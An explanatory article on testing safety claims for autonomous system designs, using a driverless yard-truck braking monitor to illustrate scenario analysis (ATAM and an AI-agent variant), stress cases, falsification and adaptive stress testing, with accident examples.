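# Testing Safety Claims About Autonomous System Designs: Scenarios, Stress Cases, Failure-Mode Walkthroughs and Formal Proof

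## What an architectural safety claim says

Autonomous systems are machines that can operate independently of human control. Some are not new. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of London's Docklands Light Railway, which has a good safety record and runs in fairly controlled surroundings, where barriers keep people off the tracks and signals control the traffic. Driverless cars, and robots that share a factory floor with workers, have to cope with surroundings that nobody controls. Many of them also depend on machine learning, where engineers train software on examples instead of writing down the rule it should follow, so a safety engineer has no written rule to check.

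Designers often leave the learned component as it is and add a much simpler component that can overrule it. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered for control systems. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) lists its three parts: a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. The argument is that the system will be safe if the monitor and the safe controller work, almost regardless of what the learned component does.

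An architectural safety claim states that a system avoids some harm because of how its parts are arranged. Architecture here means the parts of a system, what each may do, and how they connect. The standard definition, in *Architecture (glossary)* from SEBoK, a reference work for systems engineers, is broader and also includes the principles behind a system's design and evolution. In its guidance on autonomous systems, the Safety Critical Systems Club (2020), a professional network, distinguishes architecture from computation. In a self-driving car, route planning is a computation, while a sanity check on the planned route is part of the architecture. A better route planner might make the car safer, but that improvement would not come from the architecture.

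### Losses and hazards

A claim that a design avoids harm has to name the harm. The usual terms come from hazard analysis. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines a loss as an outcome that the people responsible for a system want to prevent, such as an injury, and a hazard as a state of the system that leads to a loss when outside conditions are bad enough. In its example of a nuclear power plant, engineers cannot control the wind, and perhaps not the location of the nearest city, but they can control whether the plant releases radioactive material, so the release is the hazard.

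Brake failure is a possible cause of a hazard rather than a hazard itself. Being in flight can end badly for an aircraft, but it isn't a hazard either, because a hazard is a state to be prevented and aircraft are built to fly.

Developers gather their claims about losses and hazards in a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

### The yard truck

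Take a driverless truck that moves trailers around a freight yard. A learned planner steers it and sets its speed, and it travels at v = 10 m/s (36 km/h). The loss to prevent is an injury or a damaged trailer. The hazard is that the truck gets too close to an obstacle to stop in time. Next to the planner sits a simple monitor, which applies the brakes when the gap to an obstacle falls to

v·t + v²/(2b) + m

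Here t is the reaction time, 0.2 s; b is the deceleration under braking, 5 m/s²; and m is a safety margin of 1 m. The truck covers 10 × 0.2 = 2 m before the brakes engage and 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 m while braking. With the margin, the total is 13 m. The truck stops after 12 m, 1 m short of the obstacle.

The truck's formula is similar to, but simpler than, one that developers already use. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of driving rules that pair a distance condition with a braking response (*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, 2022). *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) analyses its rule for following another vehicle. Intel and Mobileye were running RSS in their test fleet at the time. If the vehicle in front is stationary and the one behind does not speed up during its reaction time, the RSS distance reduces to the first two terms of the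 truck's formula.

"The monitor will always stop the truck in time" is how a brochure would put the claim. In full it reads:

> A truck travelling at 10 m/s will stop at least 1 m short of an obstacle, whatever the learned planner does, provided that the obstacle is stationary, the monitor detects it before the gap closes to 13 m, the brakes take effect within 0.2 s, the truck does not speed up in the meantime, and the brakes deliver a deceleration of at least 5 m/s².

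The margin protects against small errors in these conditions, but it is thin. The table varies one condition at a time.

| Condition | Value in the claim | Value at which the 1 m margin is gone |
|---|---|---|
| Braking | at least 5 m/s² | about 4.5 m/s² |
| Delay | at most 0.2 s | 0.3 s |
| Obstacle | stationary | approaching at about 0.45 m/s |
| Detection | before 13 m | at 12 m |

The values in the right-hand column are all ordinary. Koopman and colleagues list slopes, curves, slippery surfaces, overheated or wet brakes, and worn tyres as conditions that weaken braking. A 5% downhill slope reduces the truck's deceleration by about 0.5 m/s², which is enough on its own for the truck to reach the obstacle.

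The delay has to include the time spent waiting for the next sensor reading. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) tested a comparable monitor on a simulated car whose laser scanner took two readings a second. A truck with that scanner, moving at 10 m/s, would travel 5 m between readings.

People walk around in freight yards. If someone walks towards the truck at 1 m/s, the truck is still moving at about 2.6 m/s when it hits them, even if the monitor brakes exactly when it should. Bansal and colleagues also assume stationary obstacles. They note that their guarantee still holds for obstacles moving away, but leave crossing traffic as an open problem.

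The design's laser-based detector is proven to find an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle is at least kx + c tall, where k and c depend on the sensor and the algorithm. The further away an obstacle is, the taller it has to be. The claim "detects it before 13 m" therefore applies only to obstacles tall enough to show up at 13 m, and a loose pallet may not be.

### Three kinds of claim

Claims about the truck come in three kinds, and it matters which one a designer is making, because different evidence refutes each.

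A structural claim concerns what one part of a system can do without authorization from another. In the truck's case, the claim is that no command from the planner can release the brakes once the monitor has applied them. The phrase "whatever the learned planner does" depends on this. An engineer can refute the claim by finding one path around the monitor, perhaps a maintenance port that writes directly to the brake controller. This doesn't require a crash or even a test drive. A million kilometres without an incident would not outweigh the finding, because the path might never have been used.

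Bansal and colleagues show that adding one connection to a design can invalidate its safety guarantee. In their initial design, a learned obstacle detector works alongside a simple one in a separate safety layer, which they assume to be free of faults. A fault in the learned detector, or in the software that prepares its input, cannot get past the safety layer. But if the safety layer also reads that prepared input, a single fault in the preparation software can corrupt both detectors, and the guarantee no longer holds.

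Bansal and colleagues allow the safety layer to use the learned lane detector, since lane detection and obstacle detection do not depend on each other. This spares the car from braking for obstacles in other lanes. They prove that the original guarantee still holds, but it does so only because it never covered the case in which lane detection fails as well. Suppose that a lane fault causes the whole system to fail with probability 0.2, that an unguarded obstacle fault does so with probability 0.5, and that a lane fault corrupts the safety layer with probability 0.5. When both learned detectors are faulty, their equations give a failure probability of 0.4 if the safety layer uses the lane detector, 0.2 if it does not, and 0.6 if there is no safety layer. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and think it worth making, but a reader told only that the guarantee was preserved would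 not know about it.

Behavioural claims have the form "the system never does X". The truck's full claim, that it never hits a stationary obstacle under the listed conditions, is behavioural. One collision under those conditions refutes it. The claim can be false even if the wiring is perfect, because a system can misbehave when every part works. Leveson and Thomas describe the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose software had to shut down the descent engines at touchdown. Sensors on the legs signalled touchdown, but they also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected these false signals, but the software's requirements did not mention them. The software shut down the engines 40 m above the surface.

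A quantitative claim gives an upper limit on the rate of harm, for example that the truck injures someone less than once in 10 million operating hours. A single injury does not refute such a claim. Refuting it requires a count of events and a measure of exposure, though a few events can be enough. Leveson and Thomas cite a manufacturer's estimate that cells in an aircraft's lithium-ion batteries would vent once in 10 million flight hours. In 2013, two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. Two weeks contain 336 hours, so about 30,000 of these aircraft would have had to fly around the clock for even one such event to be expected at the stated rate.

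Real claims can be hard to classify. Outrider, a company that makes driverless yard trucks, announced in 2025 that its safety system addresses over 200,000 hazards with 14 safety mechanisms, according to Robotics 24/7's *Outrider releases safety system for driverless yard operations*. Leveson and Thomas recommend grouping system-level hazards once there are more than about seven to ten, so the 200,000 are presumably something much finer, such as individual causes. "Addresses" could mean that a mechanism exists for each one, that the mechanism always works, or that it works often enough, and the wording doesn't specify which. The testing organisation TÜV SÜD had assessed the approach, but The Robot Report describes that assessment as preliminary.

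### The right specification

Getting from "the monitor can always brake" to "the truck never hits anything" takes assumptions about the world. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, sets out the logic. A requirement R is a condition that people want to hold in the world. A specification S is the exact statement of what the machine must or must not do, in terms of things the machine can sense or control. Between them stand facts about the environment, E. The designer's job is to show that R follows from E and S together:

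E, S ⊢ R

Jackson's example is a lift. Passengers want the car to stop level with the floor, but the software can only switch a motor. To stop the car in the right place, it relies on the fact that a rising car halts 8 inches after the motor switches off. The safety claim about the truck has the same structure. R is that the truck does not hit the obstacle. S is that the monitor orders full braking when the measured gap falls to 13 m. E covers everything about tyres, slopes and pedestrians. If E is false, the truck can run someone over even though the monitor satisfies S.

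Engineers verify a product by checking whether it meets its specification, and validate it by checking whether the specification was the right one. NASA's systems engineering guidance describes validation as checking whether the product accomplishes its purpose in the intended environment. NASA also warns that a system can pass verification and then fail validation.

A Lufthansa Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in September 1993 was designed to keep its thrust reversers locked until the shock absorbers on both main landing gears were compressed. Reversers redirect engine thrust to slow an aircraft and are dangerous in the air. The ground spoilers, wing panels that help with braking, had a similar lock, but high wheel speed on both sides could also release it. According to the official accident report, in a transcription from the University of Bielefeld (1996), the right gear touched down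 770 m along a wet runway, and the left gear followed nine seconds later, at 1,525 m. The reversers and spoilers unlocked only then. The aircraft left the end of the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment, and two people died.

The locks worked as specified. The specification counted the aircraft as on the ground only when two shock absorbers were compressed, and for nine seconds the aircraft was on the ground without meeting that condition. It had also come in about 20 knots too fast with a tailwind, and the official probable cause, as the accident archive BAAA reproduces it, was incorrect decisions and actions by the crew. Leveson and Thomas describe a Tupolev landing in Moscow in 2012 in which the same sort of lock kept the reversers locked after a soft touchdown in a crosswind. The pilots, expecting reverse thrust, applied high engine power and accelerated towards the embankment.

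Formulas need validating too. The RSS following distance compares the places where two vehicles come to rest, and Koopman and colleagues noticed that this doesn't quite guarantee that the vehicles never touch. For example, suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s when the front car brakes at 4 m/s², and the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² after a reaction time of 1 s. The front car stops after 50 m and the rear car after 45 m, so the formula gives a safe following distance of zero. But the rear car gains 4 m on the front one before their speeds match, so they collide if the initial gap is less than 4 m, even though the calculation is correct. Koopman and colleagues add a correction for such cases.

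### Evidence for and against

Suppose the yard truck slides on ice and hits a parked trailer because the brakes did not deliver 5 m/s². The collision refutes the assumption that the yard satisfies the claim's conditions. Strictly speaking, it does not refute the claim itself, which applies only when those conditions hold. But the safety case depended on the assumption as much as on the claim.

Every condition added to a claim makes it harder to refute and less useful. Designers can instead assume the worst conditions, but this makes the system less useful. If the monitor assumed braking of only 2 m/s² all year round, it would have to brake at 28 m instead of 13 m, and the truck would hardly move in a crowded yard. Koopman and colleagues make the same point about icy hills: people would not want to use a car that kept the following distance needed there on dry, flat roads.

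Supporting evidence is weaker than refuting evidence and applies to a narrower range of conditions. A hundred successful stops on dry asphalt support the braking figure for that surface and the loads tested. They provide very little evidence about braking in rain and none about whether the planner can bypass the monitor.

No single method supplies everything a claim needs. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats architecture, testing and verification as complementary, and holds that none of them alone can guarantee that a system will meet only behaviours its designers anticipated. Four methods matter most here:

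- In scenario analysis, reviewers describe a situation, with its trigger and conditions, and work out whether the design gives the response it should.
- Stress cases are situations that testers choose or search for because the system is likely to fail in them.
- In a failure-mode walkthrough, reviewers go through a design step by step, ask how each step can go wrong, and follow the consequences.
- Formal verification is mathematical proof that a model of a system satisfies a precise specification; *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) contains such a proof for the RSS following-distance rule.

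## Scenario analysis: asking how a design responds to described situations

Reviewers can do a scenario analysis before anyone builds the system, because they need only descriptions of the design and the situation.

"The truck meets an obstacle" is too vague to trace through a design. Software architects therefore write scenarios in six parts, which Bass, Clements and Kazman list in the slides for their textbook. Here are the six parts, with a scenario for the yard truck.

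| Part | Meaning | Yard truck |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Whoever or whatever causes the event | An unstable stack of pallets beside the lane |
| Stimulus | The event that calls for a response | A loaded pallet falls into the lane 9 m ahead |
| Environment | The conditions at the time | Dry, level ground; truck at 10 m/s; every part working |
| Artefact | The part of the system that the event affects | The monitor and the brakes |
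| Response | What the system should do | Detect the pallet and brake fully |
| Response measure | The test of whether the response was good enough | The truck stops at least 1 m short |

The truck covers 2 m before the brakes take effect, which leaves 7 m. Braking at 5 m/s² over that distance reduces the square of its speed from 100 to 100 − 2 × 5 × 7 = 30, so it hits the pallet at about 5.5 m/s, or 20 km/h. Even if the monitor had no delay, the truck would still hit the pallet at about 3.2 m/s.

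No component failed in this scenario. The monitor detected the pallet as soon as it entered the lane, and the brakes performed as the claim requires. The claim also requires the monitor to detect the obstacle before the gap closes to 13 m. A better sensor would not have met that condition, because no sensor can detect a pallet in the lane while it is still on the stack. The claim therefore also depends on a condition about the yard that nobody wrote down, which is that nothing may enter the lane less than 13 m ahead of a truck moving at full speed.

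The response measure matters here. Without it, a reviewer could report that the truck responds to falling pallets by braking, which is true.

### The Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method

The Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method (ATAM) is a procedure for collecting scenarios, choosing among them and working through the chosen ones with the system's stakeholders. Kazman, Klein and Clements (2000) divide it into nine steps in *ATAM*, a report from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. A typical agenda has three days of meetings, with a break of several weeks after the first day. In ATAM's predecessor, the Software Architecture Analysis Method (SAAM), stakeholders list possible uses and changes, and evaluators sort them into those the architecture already supports and those that would require modifying it (Kakran, Miryala and Vaidyanathan, 2026, *Agents as Architecture Evaluators*).

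An ATAM evaluation begins with the project manager explaining the system's business goals and constraints. The architect then presents the design and names its main approaches. For the truck, suppose the yard's operator wants no injuries and wants each trailer to cross the 500 m yard in under a minute. The design's main approach is a simple monitor that can overrule a learned planner.

Evaluators, architects and the project leader then build a utility tree. The root is the overall usefulness of the system, the branches are qualities it should have, and the leaves are scenarios specific enough to check. Kazman and colleagues usually see performance, modifiability, security and availability as the main branches. Safety gets a branch if somebody adds one. Each leaf receives two ratings, one for its importance to the system's success and one for how hard the architects expect it to be. Part of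 the truck's tree might look like this:

| Branch | Leaf | Importance | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | A trailer stands in the lane; the truck stops 1 m short | High | Low |
| Safety | A pallet falls 9 m ahead; the truck stops 1 m short | High | High |
| Performance | A truck crosses the 500 m yard in under a minute | High | Medium |
| Availability | The laser scanner fails; the truck stops and reports the fault within a minute | Medium | Low |

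The evaluators use the ratings to decide where to spend their limited time. After working through the highest-rated leaves, they bring in a wider group, which may include users, testers and maintenance staff, to brainstorm more scenarios. Some of these describe ordinary use and others expected growth. Exploratory scenarios put extreme demands on the design to expose unstated assumptions. Examples from the report include losing half the servers without affecting availability, and reusing 25-year-old software on a new generation of aircraft.

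The group then votes. Each person gets votes equal to 30% of the number of scenarios, rounded up, and can put them all on one scenario. In an evaluation of a dispatching system, the participants collected more than thirty scenarios, and the top five received between 12 and 28 votes each. Evaluators typically set a cutoff and analyse only the scenarios above it. They also compare the vote with the utility tree, since a disagreement may mean the architects have overlooked a whole area of concern.

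For each remaining scenario, the architect traces the event through the design and identifies the components and connections involved. For the falling pallet, the path runs from the scanner to the detection software, then to the monitor, the brake controller and the brakes. The evaluators ask how often the scanner takes a reading, how many readings the software needs before it classifies an object as real, and whether the planner can still send commands to the brake controller.

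A *risk* is a design decision that may cause trouble, or an important decision that nobody has made yet. For example, it is a risk if no one has decided whether trucks may drive at full speed beside pallet stacks.

A *sensitivity point* is a property of the design that strongly affects some quality. The truck's top speed is one. At 8 m/s the truck would cover 1.6 m before braking and 6.4 m while braking, so it would stop 1 m short of a pallet that fell 9 m ahead.

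A *tradeoff point* is a sensitivity point for more than one quality, and top speed is one too. If we ignore acceleration and braking time, the truck crosses the yard in 50 s at 10 m/s but needs 62.5 s at 8 m/s, which misses the operator's target. If it slows to 8 m/s only for a 100 m stretch beside the stacks, it takes 52.5 s and meets both targets. It would still hit a pallet that fell 5 m ahead, again at about 5.5 m/s, so the operator might prefer to move the stacks.

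Evaluators also record *non-risks*, which are good decisions that rest on assumptions. Braking at 13 m is a non-risk as long as nothing enters the lane closer than that. Non-risks may be the most useful entries for a safety claim because they put the assumptions in writing. Kazman and colleagues warn that a non-risk needs a new justification whenever its assumptions change.

ATAM is a way of finding risks. It is not meant to predict precisely how a system will behave, which its developers consider impossible early in a design. The pallet calculation is stronger than most ATAM findings because stopping distance follows from a formula. But it still relies on the figures of 0.2 s and 5 m/s², and discussion alone cannot establish that the brakes deliver 5 m/s².

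### Adapting the method to AI agents

*AgentArcEval* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) adapts ATAM to agents that run on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Rick Kazman, the lead author of the ATAM report, is a co-author. The researchers searched the literature on architecture evaluation up to January 2025, found 1,080 papers and kept 119. They concluded that none of the existing methods suited such agents without changes.

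Their main reason is that an agent makes some of its own architectural decisions. A user supplies a goal, and the agent breaks it into tasks and picks tools while running, so part of the structure does not exist when the reviewers meet. The architects can still control the guardrails, the limits within which the agent chooses. Agents also keep changing after release. AgentArcEval therefore has evaluators start from the agent's goals and any relevant regulations, then update and re-rank the scenarios during operation.

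The method includes eleven general scenarios, one each for accuracy, adaptability, efficiency, privacy, security, fairness, availability, observability, transparency, safety and contestability (a person's ability to challenge a result). Lu and colleagues accepted a scenario only if it had occurred in a real deployment and fitted the six-part form.

In the safety scenario, the source is a user, an external system or an internal monitor that detects potentially unsafe behaviour. The stimulus is an event that can make the agent behave in an unintended or harmful way, and the environment is safety-critical. The artefacts are the component that refines prompts and the one that carries out tasks. The agent should detect the threat and trigger a predefined mechanism, such as refusing the goal, halting the operation or alerting a human. The response measures are the threat detection rate, the percentage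 of unsafe events avoided, the percentage that require human intervention, and the time taken to deal with a threat.

This template needs much more detail. "An event that can cause harm" is no easier to trace through a design than "an obstacle". The scenario also leaves out harmful behaviour that goes undetected, because its source is someone or something that has already detected a problem. To calculate a detection rate, evaluators also need to know how many threats the agent missed, which the agent's own logs are unlikely to record.

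Lu and colleagues tried the method on Luna, an assistant that gives tax recommendations to Australian tax professionals. Together with the project's stakeholders, they selected the seven qualities they considered most relevant, which did not include safety, security, fairness or availability. The table lists the targets for the seven qualities and the main changes they made to the design.

| Quality | Target | Change to the design |
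|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% accurate responses, 95% correct references | Smaller units of text for retrieval; a component that re-ranks search results |
| Adaptability | 99% of valid feedback leads to a correct update | A memory for user feedback |
| Efficiency | Under 1 second for questions answered before | A check of the memory for earlier answers |
| Transparency | 95% of users understand the explanation, 95% correct references | A full list of legal sources and the model version in each answer |
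| Observability | 100% of queries, responses and feedback logged | A logging layer across all components |
| Contestability | 100% of challenges resolved within 48 hours | A record of how each challenge is resolved |
| Privacy | 99% of sensitive data filtered | Guardrails on every component, where previously only prompts had a filter |

Every number in the table is a target. Lu and colleagues report no measured accuracy, response time or filtering rate for either the old design or the new one. The case study does document that the original design had no support for adaptability, efficiency or observability, and that the team added some. That is a worthwhile result for a design review, but adding a memory doesn't show that 99% of corrections will reach it. Some targets also depend on things outside the architecture. For example, whether tax experts settle a dispute within 48 hours depends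 on how many are available. The team didn't run ordinary ATAM on the same system, so the case study can't show that the adapted version finds anything ordinary ATAM would miss.

Leaving out safety was not necessarily a mistake, since the worst thing a tax assistant does may well be to give wrong advice, which accuracy covers. Im, Vullam and McGregor, in *Architecture Level Qualitative Reasoning About Safety*, go further and propose analysing safety entirely through other qualities. They list hazards, write a safety scenario for each, and translate it into scenarios about performance, availability and so on. For example, a missed deadline that could injure someone becomes a performance scenario. But their method starts from hazards, whereas the Luna team chose its qualities by relevance to the product. Im and colleagues also concede that some failures do not come from an unmet quality requirement.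 The falling pallet looks like one of those, since the monitor met its response-time requirements.

### Scenarios for road vehicles

Engineers who test driverless cars use "scenario" a little differently, to mean a sequence of traffic scenes over time, without the desired response. A scenario becomes a test case once someone adds pass/fail criteria, as *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) explains.

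*Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) distinguishes three levels of detail for scenarios, because people and simulators need different descriptions of the same situation.

- A **functional scenario** is in words. Their example is a car following a truck in the right lane of a two-lane motorway, in a curve.
- A **logical scenario** replaces the words with parameters and gives each a range of values. The curve becomes a radius and the lanes acquire a width. "Follows" becomes the condition that the truck's position along the lane is greater than the car's. Engineers can add probability distributions for the parameters.
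- A **concrete scenario** has a single value for every parameter. Only concrete scenarios can be turned directly into tests.

For the yard, the functional scenario is that a pallet falls in front of a moving truck. A logical scenario might specify a gap of 5 to 30 m and a speed of 3 to 10 m/s, and a 9 m gap at 10 m/s is one concrete scenario. A logical scenario with continuous ranges contains infinitely many concrete ones. Even ten values for each of five parameters give 100,000 combinations. Engineers can pick representative values or search for the combination in which the design performs worst.

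Mistakes can occur between the levels. Neurohr and Möhlmann (2022), in *Scenario-based Verification and Validation of Automated Transportation Systems*, illustrate the levels with a car that hits an obstacle on a motorway. The car travels below 100 km/h in their functional scenario but at 100 to 150 km/h in their logical scenario. This is presumably a slip and has no consequences in a short article, but in a real project the tests would have covered none of the speeds that the experts had discussed. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) treats a similar mismatch, between the verbal and numerical descriptions of where a vehicle may operate, as a major source of gaps in specifications.

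Their concrete scenario puts the car 12 m from the obstacle at 125 km/h, about a third of a second away. No car could stop in that distance, so "does not collide" can't serve as a pass criterion. A tester would have to decide what a good response looks like when a collision is unavoidable, and the same goes for a pallet that lands right in front of the truck.

### Known and unknown situations

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) defines the standard's subject, "safety of the intended functionality", as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies. These include insufficient specifications, so the falling pallet is a typical case.

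*What is SOTIF*, a guide from the simulation company Ansys, explains that the standard classifies situations as known or unknown and as safe or unsafe. The yard truck can illustrate each of the four combinations.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A parked trailer, visible from 30 m away | The falling pallet, once a reviewer has described it |
| **Unknown** | A situation that nobody has thought of and the truck would handle | The falling pallet, before anyone thought of it |

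When a reviewer writes the pallet scenario, the situation moves from unknown to known because the developers are now aware of it, but the truck is as dangerous as before. Making the situation safe requires a change to the truck or the yard, such as a lower speed limit beside the stacks.

ASAM, which develops standards for the car industry, says in *Automotive Industry Insights* that developers have to show that a vehicle behaves safely in known scenarios and is sufficiently unlikely to meet unknown, unsafe ones. Scenario analysis can help a lot with the known scenarios. It can also uncover new ones, but it can't determine how many remain. Neurohr and Möhlmann consider every set of scenarios incomplete, because a road vehicle's surroundings are too complex and changeable to specify in advance. They want monitors to look for missing scenarios while the vehicle is in use. Developers need statistics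 to determine how much they can infer about the remaining situations from the ones a system has passed.

### Who chooses the scenarios

In ATAM, the people who designed the system strongly influence which parts get examined. They help build the utility tree and estimate how hard each scenario will be. In the truck's tree, they rated stopping for a parked trailer as easy because the formula guarantees it. If they are wrong, perhaps because the yard slopes, the low rating makes the error less likely to be found.

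The brainstorming session is meant to correct for this, and it can if the right people are in the room. A forklift driver knows that pallets fall, while a machine-learning engineer may never have seen it happen. Even then, the vote can eliminate the scenario. With thirty scenarios on the list, each participant has nine votes. If the forklift driver puts all nine on the falling pallet and nobody else votes for it, it falls short of the 12 votes that the fifth-place scenario received in the dispatching evaluation. Votes measure how many people are concerned and how strongly, which is a poor guide to a rare event that only one participant has witnessed.

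The stakeholders Lu and colleagues mention for Luna were software architects, developers and product managers. Tax professionals are not among them, though they are a source of the stimulus in six of the seven scenarios. Two of the paper's authors work for Empathetic AI, the company behind Luna. People close to the product therefore decided what the review would cover. That doesn't discredit the changes to the design, but the review can't support any claim about the four qualities it left out.

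Whoever sets the ranges in a logical scenario has just as much influence. If the truck is travelling at 10 m/s and a pallet falls at a distance chosen evenly between 5 and 30 m, the truck hits it in 28% of cases, because it needs 12 m to stop. If the range is 13 to 40 m instead, the truck passes every time with at least 1 m to spare. A report could label both sets of tests "falling pallets", and a reader who saw only the pass rate could not tell which range was used. The ranges therefore need their own justification, such as records of where pallets have fallen. ISO 34502, a standard on test scenarios for automated driving, includes an annex on whether traffic data are sufficient for setting parameter ranges (ISO, 2022).

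Developers can leave part of the choice of scenarios to outsiders. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) mentions a car manufacturer that derived its logical scenarios for an automated lane-keeping system from a UN regulation. This makes it harder for a company to pick only cases its design handles well. However, a regulator can also overlook a situation, and then every company that follows the regulation will overlook it.

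AI can make the list longer for very little money. Kakran and colleagues had AI agents repeat 39 published ATAM and SAAM evaluations, working from structured summaries of the systems. The most expensive run cost about $0.40, and average times ranged from two to seven minutes, whereas a human ATAM takes three to four person-weeks. The agents often listed more risks and scenarios than the human teams. For a military simulation called Wargame 2000, one agent generated an important question, missing from the human evaluation, about how much time realistic missile simulations would take.

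The agents were much worse at telling which scenarios mattered, and they frequently ranked minor details such as mismatched software dependencies above structural problems. They also missed some of what the human experts had found. Two of the paper's authors scored them between 3.2 and 3.9 out of 5 for completeness, which included finding the critical risks in the original reports. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may rank scenarios better, but the agents worked from tidy summaries, which real projects rarely provide. Kakran and colleagues recommend using the agents to draft scenarios, then having a human architect delete the unimportant ones and re-rank the rest.

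## Stress cases: searching for situations in which a design fails

A scenario analysis covers a hazard such as a falling pallet only if someone thinks of it. Testers can also look for situations in which the design fails, by choosing stress cases themselves or having a computer search for them.

A situation in which the system is likely to fail is different from one that is unlikely to happen. The truck would stop for a grand piano in the lane just as it stops for a trailer, but it may well fail in rain, which is common. A typical scenario, such as a parked trailer on a dry day, checks that the design does its ordinary job.

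In an attack, someone picks the conditions in order to do harm. A person who knows that the truck needs 12 m to stop can push a pallet into the lane 9 m ahead of it, and can do so every day. The frequency of accidental pallet falls then can't be used to estimate the frequency of collisions. The field's vocabulary blurs this distinction between attacks and accidents. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, call whatever picks the test conditions an adversary, but the term mostly represents things like wind, sensor noise and other drivers, which are not trying to cause a crash.

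### Rain and a missing sensor reading

Suppose that on a wet surface the truck's brakes deliver only 2.5 m/s², half of what the monitor assumes. From 10 m/s the truck then covers 2 m before the brakes take effect and 10²/(2 × 2.5) = 20 m while braking, so it needs 22 m, or 23 m with the margin. The monitor still triggers the brakes 13 m from the obstacle, which leaves 11 m for braking. The square of the speed falls from 100 to 100 − 2 × 2.5 × 11 = 45, and the truck hits the obstacle at about 6.7 m/s (24 km/h).

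In the next case, the surface is dry, but the laser scanner delivers no data for 0.3 s just as the gap reaches 13 m. The truck covers 3 m in that time and another 2 m before the brakes take effect. That leaves 8 m for braking, and the truck hits the obstacle at about 4.5 m/s (16 km/h).

Suppose that 1 day in 20 is wet and that 1 emergency stop in 1,000 coincides with such a sensor gap. Out of 10,000 emergency stops, about 500 end in a collision because of rain and 10 because of a gap, so rain causes about 50 times as many collisions. Each rain collision also has 2.25 times the energy of a gap collision, because energy grows with the square of speed. An engineer who has time to fix only one problem should fix the failure in rain.

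This assumes that trucks make emergency stops equally often in all weathers and that rain does not disturb the scanner. If rain does disturb it, the two will coincide, with an impact at 7.7 m/s, more often than the 1 in 20,000 expected if they were independent.

Driving more slowly is a poor fix for rain, because the monitor brakes closer to the obstacle at lower speeds. At 7 m/s it brakes 7.3 m away, but the truck needs 11.2 m to stop on the wet surface, so the truck still hits the obstacle at 4.4 m/s. As long as the formula assumes braking at 5 m/s², the truck is safe in the wet only up to about 3.2 m/s, so the engineer also has to change that figure.

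### Falsification

Testers need a search algorithm when there are too many conditions to compare by hand. A simulated drive may have hundreds of time steps, and the wind, the sensor errors and the other vehicles can change at each one. Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks for a search: finding any failure, finding the most probable failure, and estimating how probable failure is. The methods they survey treat the system as a black box, which means testers supply inputs and observe what the system does. This suits a learned planner whose internal workings nobody can interpret.

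Falsification is the search for any run that breaks the specification. Trying conditions at random is slow when failures are rare, because knowing only that a run passed doesn't help in choosing what to try next. Falsification algorithms therefore minimise a run's robustness, a number that measures how far the run is from breaking the specification. Robustness is large when the run is well within the specification, close to zero when it nearly fails, and negative when it fails.

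For the specification "the gap to the obstacle is always greater than zero", robustness is the smallest gap during the run. At 10 m/s, with an actual deceleration of b and a sensor gap of g seconds, this comes to

robustness = 11 − 50/b − 10g

A negative value is the extra distance the truck would have needed. Under the conditions in the claim, robustness is 1 m. If b drops to 4.8 m/s², robustness falls to 0.58 m, and the truck still stops in time. A pass/fail test would give both runs the same result, but the drop in robustness directs the falsification algorithm toward weaker brakes. At 4.5 m/s² robustness is −0.11 m, so the algorithm has found a counterexample. Robustness is harder to use in real cases. Corso and colleagues warn that it can change abruptly, and that variables with large numerical values can mask the effects of the others.

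### Adaptive stress testing

An algorithm that only minimizes robustness ends up with extreme conditions, such as sheet ice and a dead scanner. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, point out that in many domains some failure is almost always reachable. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into your lane at the last moment. Their method therefore looks for the most probable run that ends in failure. They tried it on a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system.

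It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. At each step the program observes the state s of the simulation and chooses a disturbance x, such as a gust of wind or an error in a sensor reading. The reward R(s, x) is:

- R_E, a fixed bonus, if the run ends in a failure;
- −d, if the run ends without one, where d is the distance by which the system escaped failure;
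- log p(x | s) at every other step, where p(x | s) is the probability of the disturbance in that state.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among runs that end in failure, the one with the highest total reward is also the most probable.

In the truck example, using natural logarithms, rain adds log(1/20) = −3.0 to the score and a sensor gap adds log(1/1,000) = −6.9. If R_E is 10, the rain collision scores about 7, the sensor-gap collision about 3, and the collision with both about 0.1, so the search returns the rain collision. The bonus R_E has to be large enough that a collision outscores a safe stop. If it were 0, the rain collision would score −3, while an uneventful dry stop that ends 1 m short would score about −1, and the program would learn to introduce neither rain nor a sensor gap.

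The method also works on software whose internal state is hidden. Lee and colleagues received the collision-avoidance system as a compiled program. Their search chose only the seeds of the simulator's random number generator, and replaying the seeds that led to a failure reproduces it.

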